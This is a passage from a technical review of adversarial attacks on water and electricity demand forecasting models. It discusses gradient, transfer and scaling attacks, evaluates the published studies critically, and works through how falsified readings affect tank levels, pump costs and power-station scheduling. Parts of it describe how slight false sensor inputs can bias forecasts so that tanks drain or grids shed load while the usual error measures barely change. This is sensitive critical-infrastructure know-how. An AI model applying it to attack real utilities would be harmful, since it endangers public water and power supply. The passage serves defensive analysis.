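Here $\mu$ is the small change and $e_i$ means that it applies only to input $i$. In the 60-input example, changing one temperature by 0.01 each way gives forecasts that differ by 0.001. Dividing by 0.02 recovers the weight of 0.05. A full gradient takes 120 queries, so a hosted forecasting service could make this approach harder by limiting queries, but the limit would not hinder an attacker who uses a substitute model.

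An attack built for one model often works on another, a property called transfer. This is partly because two good models of the same town must learn similar relations. For example, demand tends to be high if it was high the day before, so most models will give the previous day's reading a positive weight. The substitute model used to build the attack does not have to match the real one exactly. If it gets the sign right for 54 of the 60 equal weights, the six wrong changes cancel six right ones, and the shift is still 0.024 instead of 0.03. If it gets only half of the signs right, the changes cancel completely and the forecast does not shift.

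Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a similar result for attacks that limit the combined size of all changes (the square root of the sum of their squares). If the loss is roughly linear over the distance of the attack, it rises by

$$\Delta J \approx \varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla_x J\rVert_2 \cos\varphi$$

where the gradient is that of the real model and $\varphi$ is the angle between it and the substitute's gradient. With full knowledge the angle is zero and the cosine is 1. The defender can influence the size of the gradient, but has little control over how good a substitute an outsider trains. The researchers also found that simpler substitutes tend to work better, because the loss of a complex one varies more with the particular data used to train it. Their experiments covered classifiers for handwritten digits, Android malware and faces,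 not forecasts.

Evidence is mixed on whether attacks built on one forecasting model transfer to another. Su and colleagues built attacks on each of four neural networks and tried them on the other three. On data from electricity transformers, the fast gradient sign method raised the mean squared error by an average of 6.1% when the attacker knew the model and 4.3% when the attack was transferred from another. On road traffic data, the figures were 3.1% and 0.6%, and some transferred attacks slightly improved the forecasts. Attacks built on substitute models may look more dangerous when researchers train the substitutes on the same records as the real model, as *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* did. That paper acknowledges that other or smaller datasets could weaken the attack.

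An attacker may not even need a substitute model. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) observe that a good forecaster roughly preserves scale, so inflating all the readings inflates the forecast. On electricity data, this simple method caused errors similar to those of gradient attacks with small and moderate step sizes. The paper's headline figure, at least 33% more error than projected gradient descent, comes from a comparison with a small-step version, which is a weak competitor. Scaling also doesn't amplify the attacker's changes, since making the forecast 5% too high requires making the readings about 5% too high.

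### What is different about forecasting

#### The true value is still unknown

The formulas for both gradient methods contain $y$, the true value. In image classification, an attacker can find $y$ by looking at the photograph, but in demand forecasting $y$ is future demand, which nobody knows when the forecast is made.

Zhang and colleagues replace the true value with the model's own forecast from the unaltered readings and push the output away from it. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026), which studies electricity price forecasts, does the same but adds a little random noise. Without the noise, the squared difference between the forecast and itself is zero, and so is its gradient, so the first step has no direction. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* avoids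 this problem by pushing the forecast directly up or down.

Homaei and colleagues and Su and colleagues define the loss with the actual future value, which a real attacker would not have, and this affects how to read their results. Suppose the town's forecast is 20 cubic meters too high on half of all days and 20 too low on the others, and an attacker can shift it by 15. An attacker who knows the true demand can always push the forecast further from it, so every error grows to 35. An attacker without that knowledge might always push down, which makes the forecast 5 too high on half the days and 35 too low on the others. The mean absolute error is still 20, although the forecast is now 15 cubic meters too low on average.

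A utility that tracks only the MAE could miss this attack. The average of the signed errors would show it, and the RMSE would rise from 20 to 25.

#### One reading belongs to many forecasts

Most attack methods alter each input window separately, so they may raise Tuesday's 8 a.m. reading for one forecast and lower it for the next. A falsified meter, however, sends only one value for that time.

Su and colleagues measured how much an attack weakens when each reading must keep the same false value in every window that contains it, using windows of 96 readings. On the road traffic data, the fast gradient sign method raised the mean squared error of TimesNet, a convolutional network, by 86% when it could choose new false values for every window, and by 3.8% when it could not. The 3.8% figure understates the risk because the researchers adapted the method by picking one of the conflicting changes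 at random. Their own method, which adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain a reading, raised the error by 15.5%.

How far an attacker can shift a forecast depends on where they enter the system. Someone at the meter or the weather station can set only one value per reading, and that value appears in every input window that includes the reading. An intruder on the forecasting server could alter each window separately, just before it enters the model. Studies that ignore the overlap between windows describe the server attack, and they can greatly overstate the danger from a falsified sensor.

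#### Forecasts that become inputs

Some models, like the one that forecasts 96 quarter-hours for Changzhou, reuse their own predictions as inputs. In the simplest case, each step multiplies an earlier error by a constant factor $a$, so after $h$ steps the error is

$$e_h = a^h e_0$$

Over the 96 steps, an error shrinks to 38% of its original size if $a$ = 0.99 and grows to 2.6 times its original size if $a$ = 1.01. The difference between these values is too small to notice in a one-step test, but it determines whether the error from a false reading fades or dominates the forecast for the end of the day.

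Anand and Pappas prove a more general version for state-space models, which carry a set of hidden values from step to step. If the feedback loop is unstable (the equivalent of $a$ above 1), their bound on the damage grows exponentially with the forecast horizon. They tested this with a simplified linear model trained on a noisy sine wave. The error grew with the horizon, but the feedback factor stayed within 0.3% of 1, so the test provides little evidence that the growth is exponential.

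A badly unstable model would give absurd forecasts even without an attack, so its developers would probably notice. A model just above 1 is harder to spot if the utility tests it over a few hours and then uses it for several days. Models that predict all 24 hours at once, like the one Kortmann and Cramer use, do not have this loop within the day.

#### Heat and cold

Electricity demand rises in hot weather because people use air conditioning, and in cold weather where they heat with electricity. In places with electric heating, a temperature reading that is too high therefore raises the forecast in summer and lowers it in winter.

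Suppose a power company's demand rises by 30 megawatts for each degree above 22 °C and by 20 megawatts for each degree below 15 °C. The table shows how its forecast changes if a temperature reading is half a degree too high.

| True temperature | Change in forecast |
|---|---|
| 30 °C | +15 MW |
| 18 °C | 0 MW |
| 0 °C | −10 MW |

At 21.8 °C, just below the first threshold, the gradient is zero, so the fast gradient sign method would leave the temperature unchanged. But raising the reading by half a degree, to 22.3 °C, adds 9 megawatts to the forecast. Projected gradient descent may find this increase if it starts from a random point above the threshold.

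A test in mild weather could make a model look immune to false temperatures, so a utility should also test it on hot and cold days. A thermometer that reads too warm by a constant amount can make summer forecasts too high and winter forecasts too low, and these errors may partly cancel in a yearly average.

### Are complex models more fragile?

Many papers assume that more complex forecasting models are easier to attack. Kortmann and Cramer write that neural networks' many parameters and poor extrapolation can make them prone to attack. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* warns that forecasting methods become more susceptible as they become more complex and accurate. Its own results do not support this, since the plain feed-forward network, the simplest of the three models it tested, had the largest errors under attack. However, all three were neural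 networks, so the paper does not compare them with regression.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to small input changes because they behave too much like linear models. In tests on handwritten digits, their attack changed each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. It made a simple one-layer classifier fail on 99.9% of images and a deeper network fail on 89.4%. They also pointed out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can at least represent a function that stays constant around each training example.

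*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against the linear explanation in networks that consist of many linear pieces. If the explanation were right, an original input and its altered version should lie on the same piece. They did not, and the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The bound for regression is still exact, but it is only a rough guide to what happens inside a network.

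Demontis and colleagues trained a complex and a simple version of each learning algorithm they attacked directly, mostly by varying regularization, a penalty that discourages large weights. The simpler version had smaller gradients and withstood attacks better. They warn against comparing gradient sizes between different algorithms, so a regression with smaller gradients than an LSTM is not necessarily safer. It therefore makes sense for a utility to regularize whatever model it uses, and to compare different types of model by attacking them under the same physical limits.

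Comparing networks by the percentage increase in their error can mislead. Su and colleagues report how much their strongest consistent attack raised each network's mean squared error on the road traffic data. SegRNN, a recurrent network, looks the most robust, with an increase of 4%, compared with 11.4% for iTransformer, a transformer. But iTransformer's error under attack was 0.459, lower than the other three networks' errors on clean data. SegRNN had the highest error of the four both on clean data (0.694) and under attack (0.722).

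## Water consumption: attack tests and effects on supply

Homaei and colleagues appear to have published the only attack test on a water demand forecast, and nobody seems to have repeated it. They did not test how a wrong forecast affects pumps, tanks and pressure, so evidence on those effects has to come from other studies, most of which did not involve an attacker.

### The attack on the Spanish network

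The researchers, from the University of Extremadura, targeted the forecasting model in CAUCCES, a digital twin they developed with the company Ambling Ingeniería y Servicios. A digital twin is a computer model of a physical network that is kept up to date with live sensor data. CAUCCES uses an LSTM to forecast water consumption from daily records of consumption and temperature.

The researchers assumed white-box access and applied the fast gradient sign method to each day's scaled consumption and temperature. The attack did not change the trained model, so it is an evasion attack, although the paper often calls it poisoning. The table shows the errors of two models, labeled LSTM and LSTM+, after the single-step attack.

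| ε | LSTM: MAE | LSTM: RMSE | LSTM: MAPE | LSTM+: MAE | LSTM+: RMSE | LSTM+: MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no attack) | 12.3 | 20.7 | 24.4% | 12.3 | 20.4 | 25.0% |
| 0.001 | 12.7 | 20.9 | 25.3% | 12.8 | 20.7 | 26.1% |
| 0.005 | 14.0 | 21.7 | 28.6% | 14.5 | 21.9 | 30.4% |
| 0.008 | 14.9 | 22.4 | 31.1% | 15.7 | 22.8 | 33.5% |
| 0.01 | 15.6 | 22.8 | 32.8% | 16.6 | 23.4 | 35.6% |

The error grows almost exactly in proportion to ε. Each additional 0.001 adds about 0.84 percentage points to the MAPE of the LSTM and about 1.07 points to that of LSTM+. Within the tested range, even the smallest manipulation raises the error, which never jumps suddenly as ε increases.

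The table also gives a minimum for how far the forecasts moved, because an error cannot grow by more than the forecast moves. At ε = 0.01, the LSTM forecast therefore moved by at least 8.3% of the day's consumption on average, and the LSTM+ forecast by at least 10.6%.

The RMSE gives a hint of how evenly the damage fell across the days. If an attack adds the same amount $c$ to the absolute error of every day, the new RMSE is

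$$\sqrt{\text{RMSE}^2 + 2c \cdot \text{MAE} + c^2}$$

where RMSE and MAE are the values without an attack. The LSTM's MAE rose by 3.23, and putting this in for $c$ gives an RMSE of 22.7, close to the reported 22.8. For LSTM+, the formula gives 23.2 and the reported value is 23.4. So the attack probably made good and bad days worse by similar amounts, without many spectacular failures.

That pattern fits the test method, because the researchers used the actual future consumption to push every forecast away from it. A real attacker, who would not know future consumption, would raise the average error by less with the same ε.

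The paper also describes variants that change the size of the perturbation over time. The researchers consider these harder to notice but did not test them against any detection method.

### Weaknesses of the study

The LSTM tested by Homaei and colleagues had an error of about 25% even before it was attacked. In the Italian competition, the mean error mostly stayed below 10% of average inflow, even though hourly forecasts are usually harder than forecasts of daily totals. The two error measures differ, but 25% is still high. Homaei and colleagues do not compare the LSTM with a simple average of recent weeks, so it is unclear whether water demand in this network is hard to predict or the model is poor. A utility would have little reason to plan its pumping around such a forecast, even without an attack.

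The LSTM and LSTM+ are equally accurate on clean data, with an MAE of 12.3 each, yet the attack raised the MAE of LSTM+ by about 30% more than that of the LSTM. Some design choice evidently made LSTM+ more sensitive to the attack without making it more accurate. This comparison could have been the most useful result for a utility, but the paper never defines LSTM+, so a reader can't tell which design choice was responsible.

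Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The text gives an MAE above 18 at ε = 0.01, but the highest value in the tables is 16.6. The abstract reports a rise in MAPE from 26%, but the clean values in the tables are 24.4% and 25.0%. The text describes the iterative attack as stronger than the single-step attack at every limit, but at ε = 0.001 both attacks produce the same LSTM errors.

A more serious gap is that the paper doesn't compare the attack with random errors of the same size, which would probably do much less harm. Without that comparison, the table shows that the model is sensitive to its inputs, but not how much more harm an attack does than slightly inaccurate meters would. The paper also doesn't give the number of days in each input window, so it is hard even to estimate the difference.

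The researchers also do not mention requiring a day's reading to be the same in every window that contains it, so the results may overstate what someone could do by falsifying a meter.

The paper lists 13 kinds of protection, from encryption to adversarial training (training on manipulated examples), but tests none of them. According to its introduction, the platform lowers operating costs, but the results include no cost figures.

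The study is good evidence that one water forecasting model responds to changes too small for an operator to question. Because it covers only one network and one type of model, and assumes an attacker who knows more than any real one would, it is weak evidence of the effect's size at other utilities.

### A similar test on German rivers

The closest comparable research concerns river flow. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Hydrological Models* (2026) tests two models that predict daily river flow in 1,347 German catchments from rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation. One is an LSTM, and the other is HBV, a conventional hydrological model that simulates how water moves through snow, soil and groundwater.

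The researchers changed the rainfall inputs by 0.2 millimeters a day and the temperature inputs by 0.2 °C. Ordinary errors in the German weather data are larger, about 1 to 2 millimeters and 0.6 °C. They scored the models by the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which combines correlation, bias and variability and equals 1 for a perfect prediction. The attack lowered the LSTM's median score from 0.833 to 0.728 and HBV's from 0.681 to 0.517. Even under attack, the LSTM scored higher than HBV did without an attack.

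This result bears on whether complex models are more fragile. The LSTM, a neural network, was more robust than HBV, a different kind of model. HBV's lower initial accuracy could have explained the difference, but the LSTM lost less accuracy even when the researchers compared catchments with similar starting scores.

The river results otherwise resemble those from the Spanish network. The error usually grew roughly in proportion to the size of the change, catastrophic failures were rare, and an iterative attack on several catchments did hardly more damage than a single-step attack. In one catchment, the researchers also tried 100 random patterns of changes, and the predicted flow again changed roughly in proportion. Small input changes therefore seem to generally produce proportional changes in these models' predictions, whether or not they come from an attack.

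These findings make the pattern of the Spanish results more believable, but they can't confirm the size of the effects. Rain directly drives river flow, while a demand model relies heavily on past consumption, which an attacker may be able to falsify too. The researchers also used the true river flow to build the attack, which gave them the same unrealistic advantage as Homaei and colleagues.

### How a forecast becomes a pump schedule

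Utilities typically program their pumps for the next 24 hours, according to Alvisi and colleagues. If a network has a tank, the pumps can fill it at night, when electricity is often cheaper, and the tank can then supply the morning peak. The schedule has to keep the tank from overflowing and leave enough water in reserve for fires and breakdowns.

The volume of water in the tank follows a simple balance:

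$$V_{t+1} = V_t + P_t - D_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the volume at the start of period $t$, $P_t$ is what the pumps deliver during the period and $D_t$ is what customers use. The schedule relies on forecast demand, $\hat{D}_t$, instead. If the pumps then follow the schedule, the actual volume after $T$ periods differs from the planned volume $\hat{V}_T$ by

$$V_T - \hat{V}_T = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (D_t - \hat{D}_t)$$

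Forecast errors accumulate in the tank, so an overestimate in one hour offsets an underestimate in another. The usual error measures ignore whether a forecast is too high or too low, so they can be a poor guide to the effect on supply. Suppose a town uses 800 cubic meters on a hot day, or about 33 an hour. A forecast that misses by 100% of average hourly demand for one hour leaves the tank 33 cubic meters off plan, while one that is only 10% too low all day leaves it 80 cubic meters short.

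The attack that causes the largest forecast errors may not have the largest effect on the tank's water level. If an attack raises high forecasts and lowers low ones, much of its effect on the tank cancels over several days. An attack that always lowers the forecast might barely change the MAE, but it would drain the tank a little further each day unless someone corrected the pumping schedule.

### A town with one tank

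This example uses the invented town on that hot day and assumes that demand is even within each period. The tank holds 600 cubic meters and contains 300 at midnight, and the operator wants to keep at least 150 in reserve. The pump can deliver up to 60 cubic meters an hour. False readings have made the forecast 10% too low, so the operator schedules 720 cubic meters of pumping instead of 800. Half of the pumping is scheduled before 6 a.m., when electricity is cheap.

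| Period | Forecast demand | Actual demand | Pumped | Planned volume at end | Actual volume at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 a.m. | 72 | 80 | 360 | 588 | 580 |
| 6 a.m. to noon | 252 | 280 | 120 | 456 | 420 |
| Noon to 6 p.m. | 180 | 200 | 120 | 396 | 340 |
| 6 p.m. to midnight | 216 | 240 | 120 | 300 | 220 |

The day ends with 220 cubic meters in the tank, 80 fewer than planned but still above the reserve. Customers notice nothing, even if the operator never looks at the tank level.

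The result depends on how much water the tank held at the start. If it had held 200 cubic meters at midnight, it would have contained 240 at 6 p.m. It would then lose 20 cubic meters an hour, because the town uses 40 and the pump delivers 20. The volume would fall below the reserve at 10:30 p.m. and reach 120 by midnight. Taps would still run, but a large fire or a burst main that night could leave the town short of water.

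A forecast error that repeats every day is more dangerous than one that lasts a single day. Suppose the tank starts with 300 cubic meters again, every day is equally hot, the forecast stays 10% too low and nobody adjusts the schedule. The tank then loses 80 cubic meters a day. It falls below the reserve late on the second day and runs dry at 11 p.m. on the fourth.

A real operator would probably check the tank long before then. Suppose the schedule starts each midnight from the measured volume and aims to bring the tank back to 300 cubic meters. On the second day, the town pumps 720 cubic meters for the forecast demand plus 80 for the shortfall, which equals the 800 it uses. The tank ends every day at 220, so the false forecast lowers the reserve by 80 cubic meters once instead of emptying the tank.

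The operator can also correct the schedule during the day. At noon the tank holds 420 cubic meters instead of the planned 456, so demand is running above the forecast. The pump is then delivering 20 cubic meters an hour and can deliver 60, so two hours at full speed would supply the extra 80 cubic meters.

This correction requires spare pumping capacity. Suppose the operator relied on the low forecast and took the pump out of service for maintenance, leaving a smaller one that delivers 30 cubic meters an hour. That is 720 cubic meters a day, just enough to meet the forecast demand. The tank now loses 80 cubic meters a day even if the operator notices at once, because the operator cannot pump faster until the larger pump is back. A wrong forecast does the most harm when it leads to a decision that takes time to reverse.

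The correction also requires a true reading of the tank level. If a network sends its level and flow readings through the same controller, one intruder may gain control of both. The 2026 attacks on US water systems showed that outsiders can reach such controllers. The operator might then see a reading at the planned level while the tank was emptying. A float switch that starts the pump when the tank is low, without using the network, would still work.

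If the forecast is 10% too high, the same tank ends the day 80 cubic meters fuller than planned, unless it fills up and the pump stops early. Water then stays in the tank longer, which can reduce its quality, but one day is unlikely to matter.

The example omits leaks, multiple pressure zones and limits on how much water the source can supply, among other things. In networks without storage, pumps have to follow demand as it happens, usually by responding to pressure, so a daily forecast matters less for running them. The Italian competition excluded districts with storage, so even its large errors do not show how often a forecast would have caused problems at a tank.

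### Pressure

When a raised tank supplies a network by gravity, the water level in the tank sets the pressure. Each meter of height adds about 0.1 bar. If the town's tank has a floor area of 150 square meters, a shortfall of 80 cubic meters lowers the level by 80/150, or about half a meter. That reduces the pressure by about 0.05 bar, which is too little to notice in the shower. Pressure drops sharply only once the tank is empty and the pump delivers less than people use, and homes on high ground then lose their water first.

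A wrong demand estimate can also mislead operators about pressure where they have no sensors. In *Conformal Prediction-Driven Adaptive Sampling for Digital Water Twins*, Homaei, Tarif and colleagues (2025) simulated three benchmark networks and measured demand at only 40% of the points. LSTMs estimated the rest, and a hydraulic simulator calculated the pressures. Measuring the points with the most uncertain forecasts instead of random ones reduced the errors in both demand and pressure by about a third. In the smallest network, for example, the pressure error fell from 1.24 to 0.82 meters of water.

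With better demand estimates, low pressure also went undetected less often. The researchers counted how often the true pressure was below 20 meters (about 2 bar) but the calculated pressure was not. This happened in 0.34% to 0.58% of cases with random measuring points, depending on the network, and in 0.19% to 0.32% with the better-chosen points.

In all three networks, each liter per second of demand error came with about 0.65 meters of pressure error. Such a uniform ratio is surprising because the networks range from 31 to 388 points and have different pipes, so a utility should calculate its own ratio rather than borrow this one. Random sensor noise reduced accuracy by less than 5%, but the researchers did not test deliberately chosen errors.

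### Energy costs

Pumping a volume $V$ of water up a height $H$ takes the energy

$$E = \frac{\rho g V H}{\eta}$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\eta$ the efficiency of the pump. If the town's pump lifts water by 50 meters at 70% efficiency, the missing 80 cubic meters take about 16 kilowatt-hours. At $0.175 per kilowatt-hour this costs $2.70, so even if the utility has to buy the electricity at twice the price, the false forecast costs less than $3 extra. A city that uses a thousand times as much water would pay a thousand times as much. Some utilities also pay a charge for their highest power use of the month, so a few hours of hurried pumping can cost them more than the energy alone.

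Very little research measures what a forecast is worth to the operator. According to the abstract of *Evaluating the Value of Water Demand Forecasts for Real-Time Operation*, by Hao, Cominola and colleagues, studies of forecasting mostly judge models by accuracy, while most studies of network control assume perfect knowledge of future demand or use constants such as past averages.

In *A Water Demand Forecast-informed Framework for Optimal Control*, Hao, Cominola and colleagues (2024) used demand forecasts to control pumps and a valve in a simulated water network for a rural Dutch town of about 10,000 people. They trained several forecasting models on ten years of five-minute demand readings and fed the most accurate forecasts into a model predictive controller, which plans the coming hours, carries out the first step, checks the state of the network and plans again. The controller set seven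 pumps and the valve, and had to keep enough water in five tanks. With 24-hour forecasts, it could use about 18% less energy than control by fixed rules.

These are initial findings from a conference abstract, and the 18% reflects both the forecast and the controller's pump optimization, which the fixed rules lack. To isolate the forecast's effect, the researchers would have to run the same controller with a perfect forecast, a simple average and a deliberately falsified forecast. The run with the falsified forecast would show how an attack like the one on the Spanish model affects the cost of running a network, but nobody seems to have published one.

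The Dutch figure suggests how much a utility might lose by abandoning a forecast it no longer trusts and going back to fixed rules. Energy use would rise from 82% to 100% of the old level, an increase of about 22%. That would be expensive, but the town would still have water. If the utility kept using a false forecast, its losses could be smaller or larger.

### False readings in pump scheduling

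Albustami and Taha (2025), in *Breaking the Flow and the Bank*, come closer to an attack on operations, although they falsify live sensor readings rather than forecasts. They simulated two standard test networks, the small Net1 and the larger Net3, in which a program uses readings of flow, pressure and demand to choose the cheapest pump schedule. A false demand reading affects this program much as a false forecast would, because either one makes it plan for the wrong amount of water use.

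In Net3, Albustami and Taha changed the flow reading of one pump and the demand reading next to it by at most 5% for five hours. The cost of pumping over the whole day rose by 62.74%, and the effect outlasted the false readings. They attribute the increase to the pump running at less efficient speeds, which the rest of the network could not fully make up for. Extra water cannot explain the increase, since 5% more demand should take roughly 5% more energy.

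The simulation's setup may explain much of the increase. The program could choose any pump speed down to zero, but Albustami and Taha acknowledge that utilities usually set a minimum to protect their pumps and keep them efficient. If this freedom made the normal schedule unrealistically cheap, any disturbance would look large as a percentage. A utility with tighter limits on pump speed might see a much smaller rise. Albustami and Taha use a more modest figure for real cities, estimating that a lasting 5% increase could cost millions of dollars a year where pumping costs hundreds of thousands of dollars a day.

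On Net1, the test allowed changes of up to 10% between hours 11 and 20 of the simulated day. Costs did not rise until hour 15, probably because the pump was off until then. The effect of a false reading therefore depends on whether the pumps are running when it arrives, so a utility testing its scheduling program should try false readings at different times of day.

Another test on Net1 used random false readings, which require almost no knowledge of the network. Over eight hours, they changed how the pumps and tank operated and drew an extra 4,874 cubic feet (138 cubic meters) from storage. A loss of that size would use up nearly all of the 150 cubic meters that the invented town has above its reserve at midnight.

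## Electricity demand: attack tests and effects on scheduling

A town's water tank can make up for a day's wrong pumping schedule, but most power grids store little electricity, so operators have to match generation to demand at every moment. Many power stations need hours of notice to start. A wrong forecast can therefore leave a grid short of power even if it has plenty of power stations.

### How operators use the forecast

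The day before delivery, the operator decides which power stations will run in each hour. This step is called unit commitment. Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, describe the timetable in California, where the day-ahead market takes hourly schedules until 10 a.m. on the previous day. A program then looks for the cheapest schedule that meets forecast demand:

$$\min \sum_{t}\sum_{g}\left(c_g\,p_{g,t} + s_g\,z_{g,t}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{g} p_{g,t} = \hat{D}_t$$

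Here $p_{g,t}$ is the output of station $g$ in hour $t$, $c_g$ is its cost per megawatt-hour, and $s_g$ is the cost of starting it. The variable $z_{g,t}$ is 1 if the station starts in that hour and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{D}_t$ is forecast demand. Each station also has a minimum and a maximum output and a ramp limit, which caps how fast its output can change.

Operators keep some spare capacity, called reserve, in case demand is higher than forecast or a station fails. For a reserve equal to a share $r$ of forecast demand, the stations they schedule must satisfy

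$$\sum_{g} u_{g,t}\,P_g^{\max} \ge (1+r)\,\hat{D}_t$$

where $u_{g,t}$ is 1 if the station is running and $P_g^{\max}$ is its maximum output. Because this reserve is a share of the forecast, it shrinks when the forecast is too low.

On the day itself, a second program divides actual demand among the running stations as cheaply as possible. This is called economic dispatch, and California's real-time market does it every five minutes. If the running stations cannot meet demand and no other power is available, the operator has to disconnect some customers, which is called load shedding.

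### Why underestimating demand is more dangerous

Suppose a region will use 1,000 megawatts (MW) in tomorrow's peak hour. It has four power stations: A (600 MW), B (350 MW), C (100 MW) and D (100 MW). The operator prefers them in that order and wants a 3% reserve.

| Forecast (MW) | Capacity required (MW) | Stations scheduled | Their capacity (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 927 | A, B | 950 | 50 MW short |
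| 1,000 | 1,030 | A, B, C | 1,050 | Demand met |
| 1,100 | 1,133 | A, B, C, D | 1,150 | Demand met, D not needed |

The first and last forecasts are both wrong by 10%. The high one wastes perhaps a few thousand dollars on starting and running station D. The low one leaves the region 50 megawatts short. Emergency power often costs more than $1,000 per megawatt-hour, according to Hong and Lee, so covering the shortage for an hour would often cost more than $50,000. If no emergency power is available, customers lose power.

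The damage also increases in steps as the forecast error grows. A forecast of 923 megawatts, 7.7% too low, is just high enough for the operator to schedule station C, and nobody notices the error. At 920 megawatts, C stays off and the region is short of electricity. A false reading that shifts the forecast slightly may therefore have no effect on most days but a large effect on a day when the forecast is close to the level at which a station is scheduled.

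Planners build this asymmetry into their models. *Value-Oriented Forecast Combinations for Unit Commitment* (Ghazanfariharandi and Mieth, 2025) uses penalties of $25,000 per megawatt-hour of unmet demand and $50 per megawatt-hour of wasted wind power.

Forecasts that consistently err in one direction can be very expensive. *How optimistic inflow forecasts distort dispatch, prices, and contracts* (2026) simulates five years of Brazil's hydropower-dependent power system. Planning with forecasts that overestimated river inflow made average operating costs about seven times as high. Overestimating the water supply has much the same effect as underestimating demand, because in both cases operators skip cheap precautions and later need costly generation or load shedding.

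### The Swiss test

Yize Chen, Yushi Tan and Baosen Zhang of the University of Washington started this line of research in 2019 with *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*. They collected hourly data on Swiss electricity demand from January 2015 to May 2017 and day-ahead weather forecasts for Zurich, Basel, Lucerne and other cities. They trained three neural networks on 80% of the data: a feed-forward network, a simple recurrent network and an LSTM. Then they falsified the temperature forecasts by up to 4 °F (2.2 °C) and left all other inputs unchanged.

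The researchers assumed that the attacker did not know the models' parameters. One attack used a substitute model, and the other repeatedly queried the real one. The table shows the resulting MAPE.

| Model | True inputs | Attack with substitute model | Attack with queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 1.68% | 12.72% | 13.09% |
| Recurrent network | 1.58% | 9.82% | 11.68% |
| LSTM | 1.51% | 9.04% | 11.87% |

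Even changes of at most 1 °F to the temperature inputs moved the recurrent network's forecast by more than 500 megawatts in some hours. Swiss demand normally lay between 6,500 and 9,500 megawatts.

The increases in MAPE mean that the forecasts moved by at least 3% to 5% per degree Celsius of allowed change. They do not show how the models would respond to a uniformly warmer day, because the attack could raise some temperatures and lower others. An engineer can test that response separately by raising all temperatures by one degree and comparing the change in the forecast with how real demand behaves.

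To see what the false forecasts would do to a grid, the researchers simulated seven generators with a total capacity of 11,900 megawatts and a reserve of 3% of forecast demand. They scheduled the generators using the false forecasts and then dispatched them against real demand.

When the attack raised the forecasts, the grid ran more generators than it needed. Small temperature changes added little beyond start-up costs. With larger changes, the extra cost on some days was four to five times the normal hourly operating cost of about $72,000. If those figures cover whole days, the daily cost rose by about a fifth.

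Lowering the forecasts did more damage. Over 70 days, the substitute-model attack caused load shedding on 19 days (27%) and the query attack on 22 (31%). In one example, the false forecast made the operator leave a 1,500-megawatt generator off, and midday demand then exceeded the forecast by more than 1,000 megawatts. The schedules also broke ramp limits on 90% of days under the substitute-model attack and 86% under the query attack, because a false forecast can hide a steep morning rise in demand as well as lower the peak.

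### How much the failure rates prove

The study gives no failure rate for forecasts made without the attack, so it is unclear how many of these failures would have happened anyway. The recurrent network's error averages 1.58% without an attack. If its errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, demand exceeds the forecast by more than 3% in about one hour in 15. The reserve alone would not cover those hours, although the running generators often have more capacity than the schedule requires.

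In a follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2019), the same group used the Swiss data again but simulated two standard test grids with 14 and 118 nodes, including limits on how much power each line can carry. They state that no load shedding occurred with true forecasts. This makes it likely that the attack also caused most of the load shedding in the seven-generator test, but the paper does not give the missing figure for ramp limits, where the failure rates were much higher.

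Adding the lines did not make the grid safer. On the 14-node grid, attackers who knew the layout and could change temperatures by up to 5 °F caused load shedding on more than 100 of 122 test days. When they controlled the forecast for only one node, they still caused it on more than 40 days. Both grids had over 1.5 times as much generating capacity as the yearly peak, so the load shedding resulted from which generators were running and where, rather than from a lack of power stations. For the 118-node grid, Chen and colleagues show only one day, which illustrates the danger but gives little indication of how often it would arise.

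Several other simplifications probably overstate the harm from the attacks. In both studies, the real-time step can only use generators that the operator scheduled the day before. A real operator would see demand running above the forecast and could start fast generators or buy emergency power. This would be expensive, but it would prevent many of the simulated blackouts.

The 3% reserve is also small. Many grid operators hold enough reserve to replace their largest running power station. The seven generators in the first test average 1,700 megawatts each, so such a reserve would probably have covered a 1,000-megawatt shortfall. But using it for a forecast error would leave too little if a large station then failed.

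The substitute model shared training data with the real model, but this matters less than it seems to, because the query attack did not need that data and caused slightly more load shedding than the attack that used the substitute.

Winter Storm Elliott, in December 2022, gives a rough sense of what errors of this size can do. Before the storm, PJM and several utilities in the southeastern US underestimated demand by more than 10%, according to E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that's 'bigger than the weather'*. PJM's forecast for 8 a.m. on December 24, made about a day ahead, was 8.62% too low, or more than 10,000 megawatts, according to a presentation by Paul Sotkiewicz. PJM's *Winter Storm Elliott* reports that nearly 46,000 megawatts of generation were out of service at the same time.

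PJM nevertheless kept electricity flowing throughout the storm, the American Public Power Association reports. The Tennessee Valley Authority and Duke Energy, two large utilities in the Southeast, had to impose rolling outages, according to Utility Dive. MRO's *Winter Storm Elliott Report Highlights Reliability Impact* attributes the outages to power station failures combined with unexpectedly high demand. A forecast that is 9% too low therefore does not always cause a blackout, even in a crisis, but it uses up the margin a grid needs when something else fails.

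### Restoring power after a blackout

Margins are thinnest when a utility is restarting a network. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, which first appeared in October 2025, tests this case on a standard 123-node model of a local distribution network. In the test, the utility responds to a blackout by splitting the network into four microgrids, small sections that supply their own power, and reconnecting customers in up to four stages.

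Demand is unusually high just after reconnection, because heaters, refrigerators and air conditioners all start at once. The researchers model it as

$$P(t) = P_0\left(1 + a\,e^{-(t-t_0)/\tau}\right)$$

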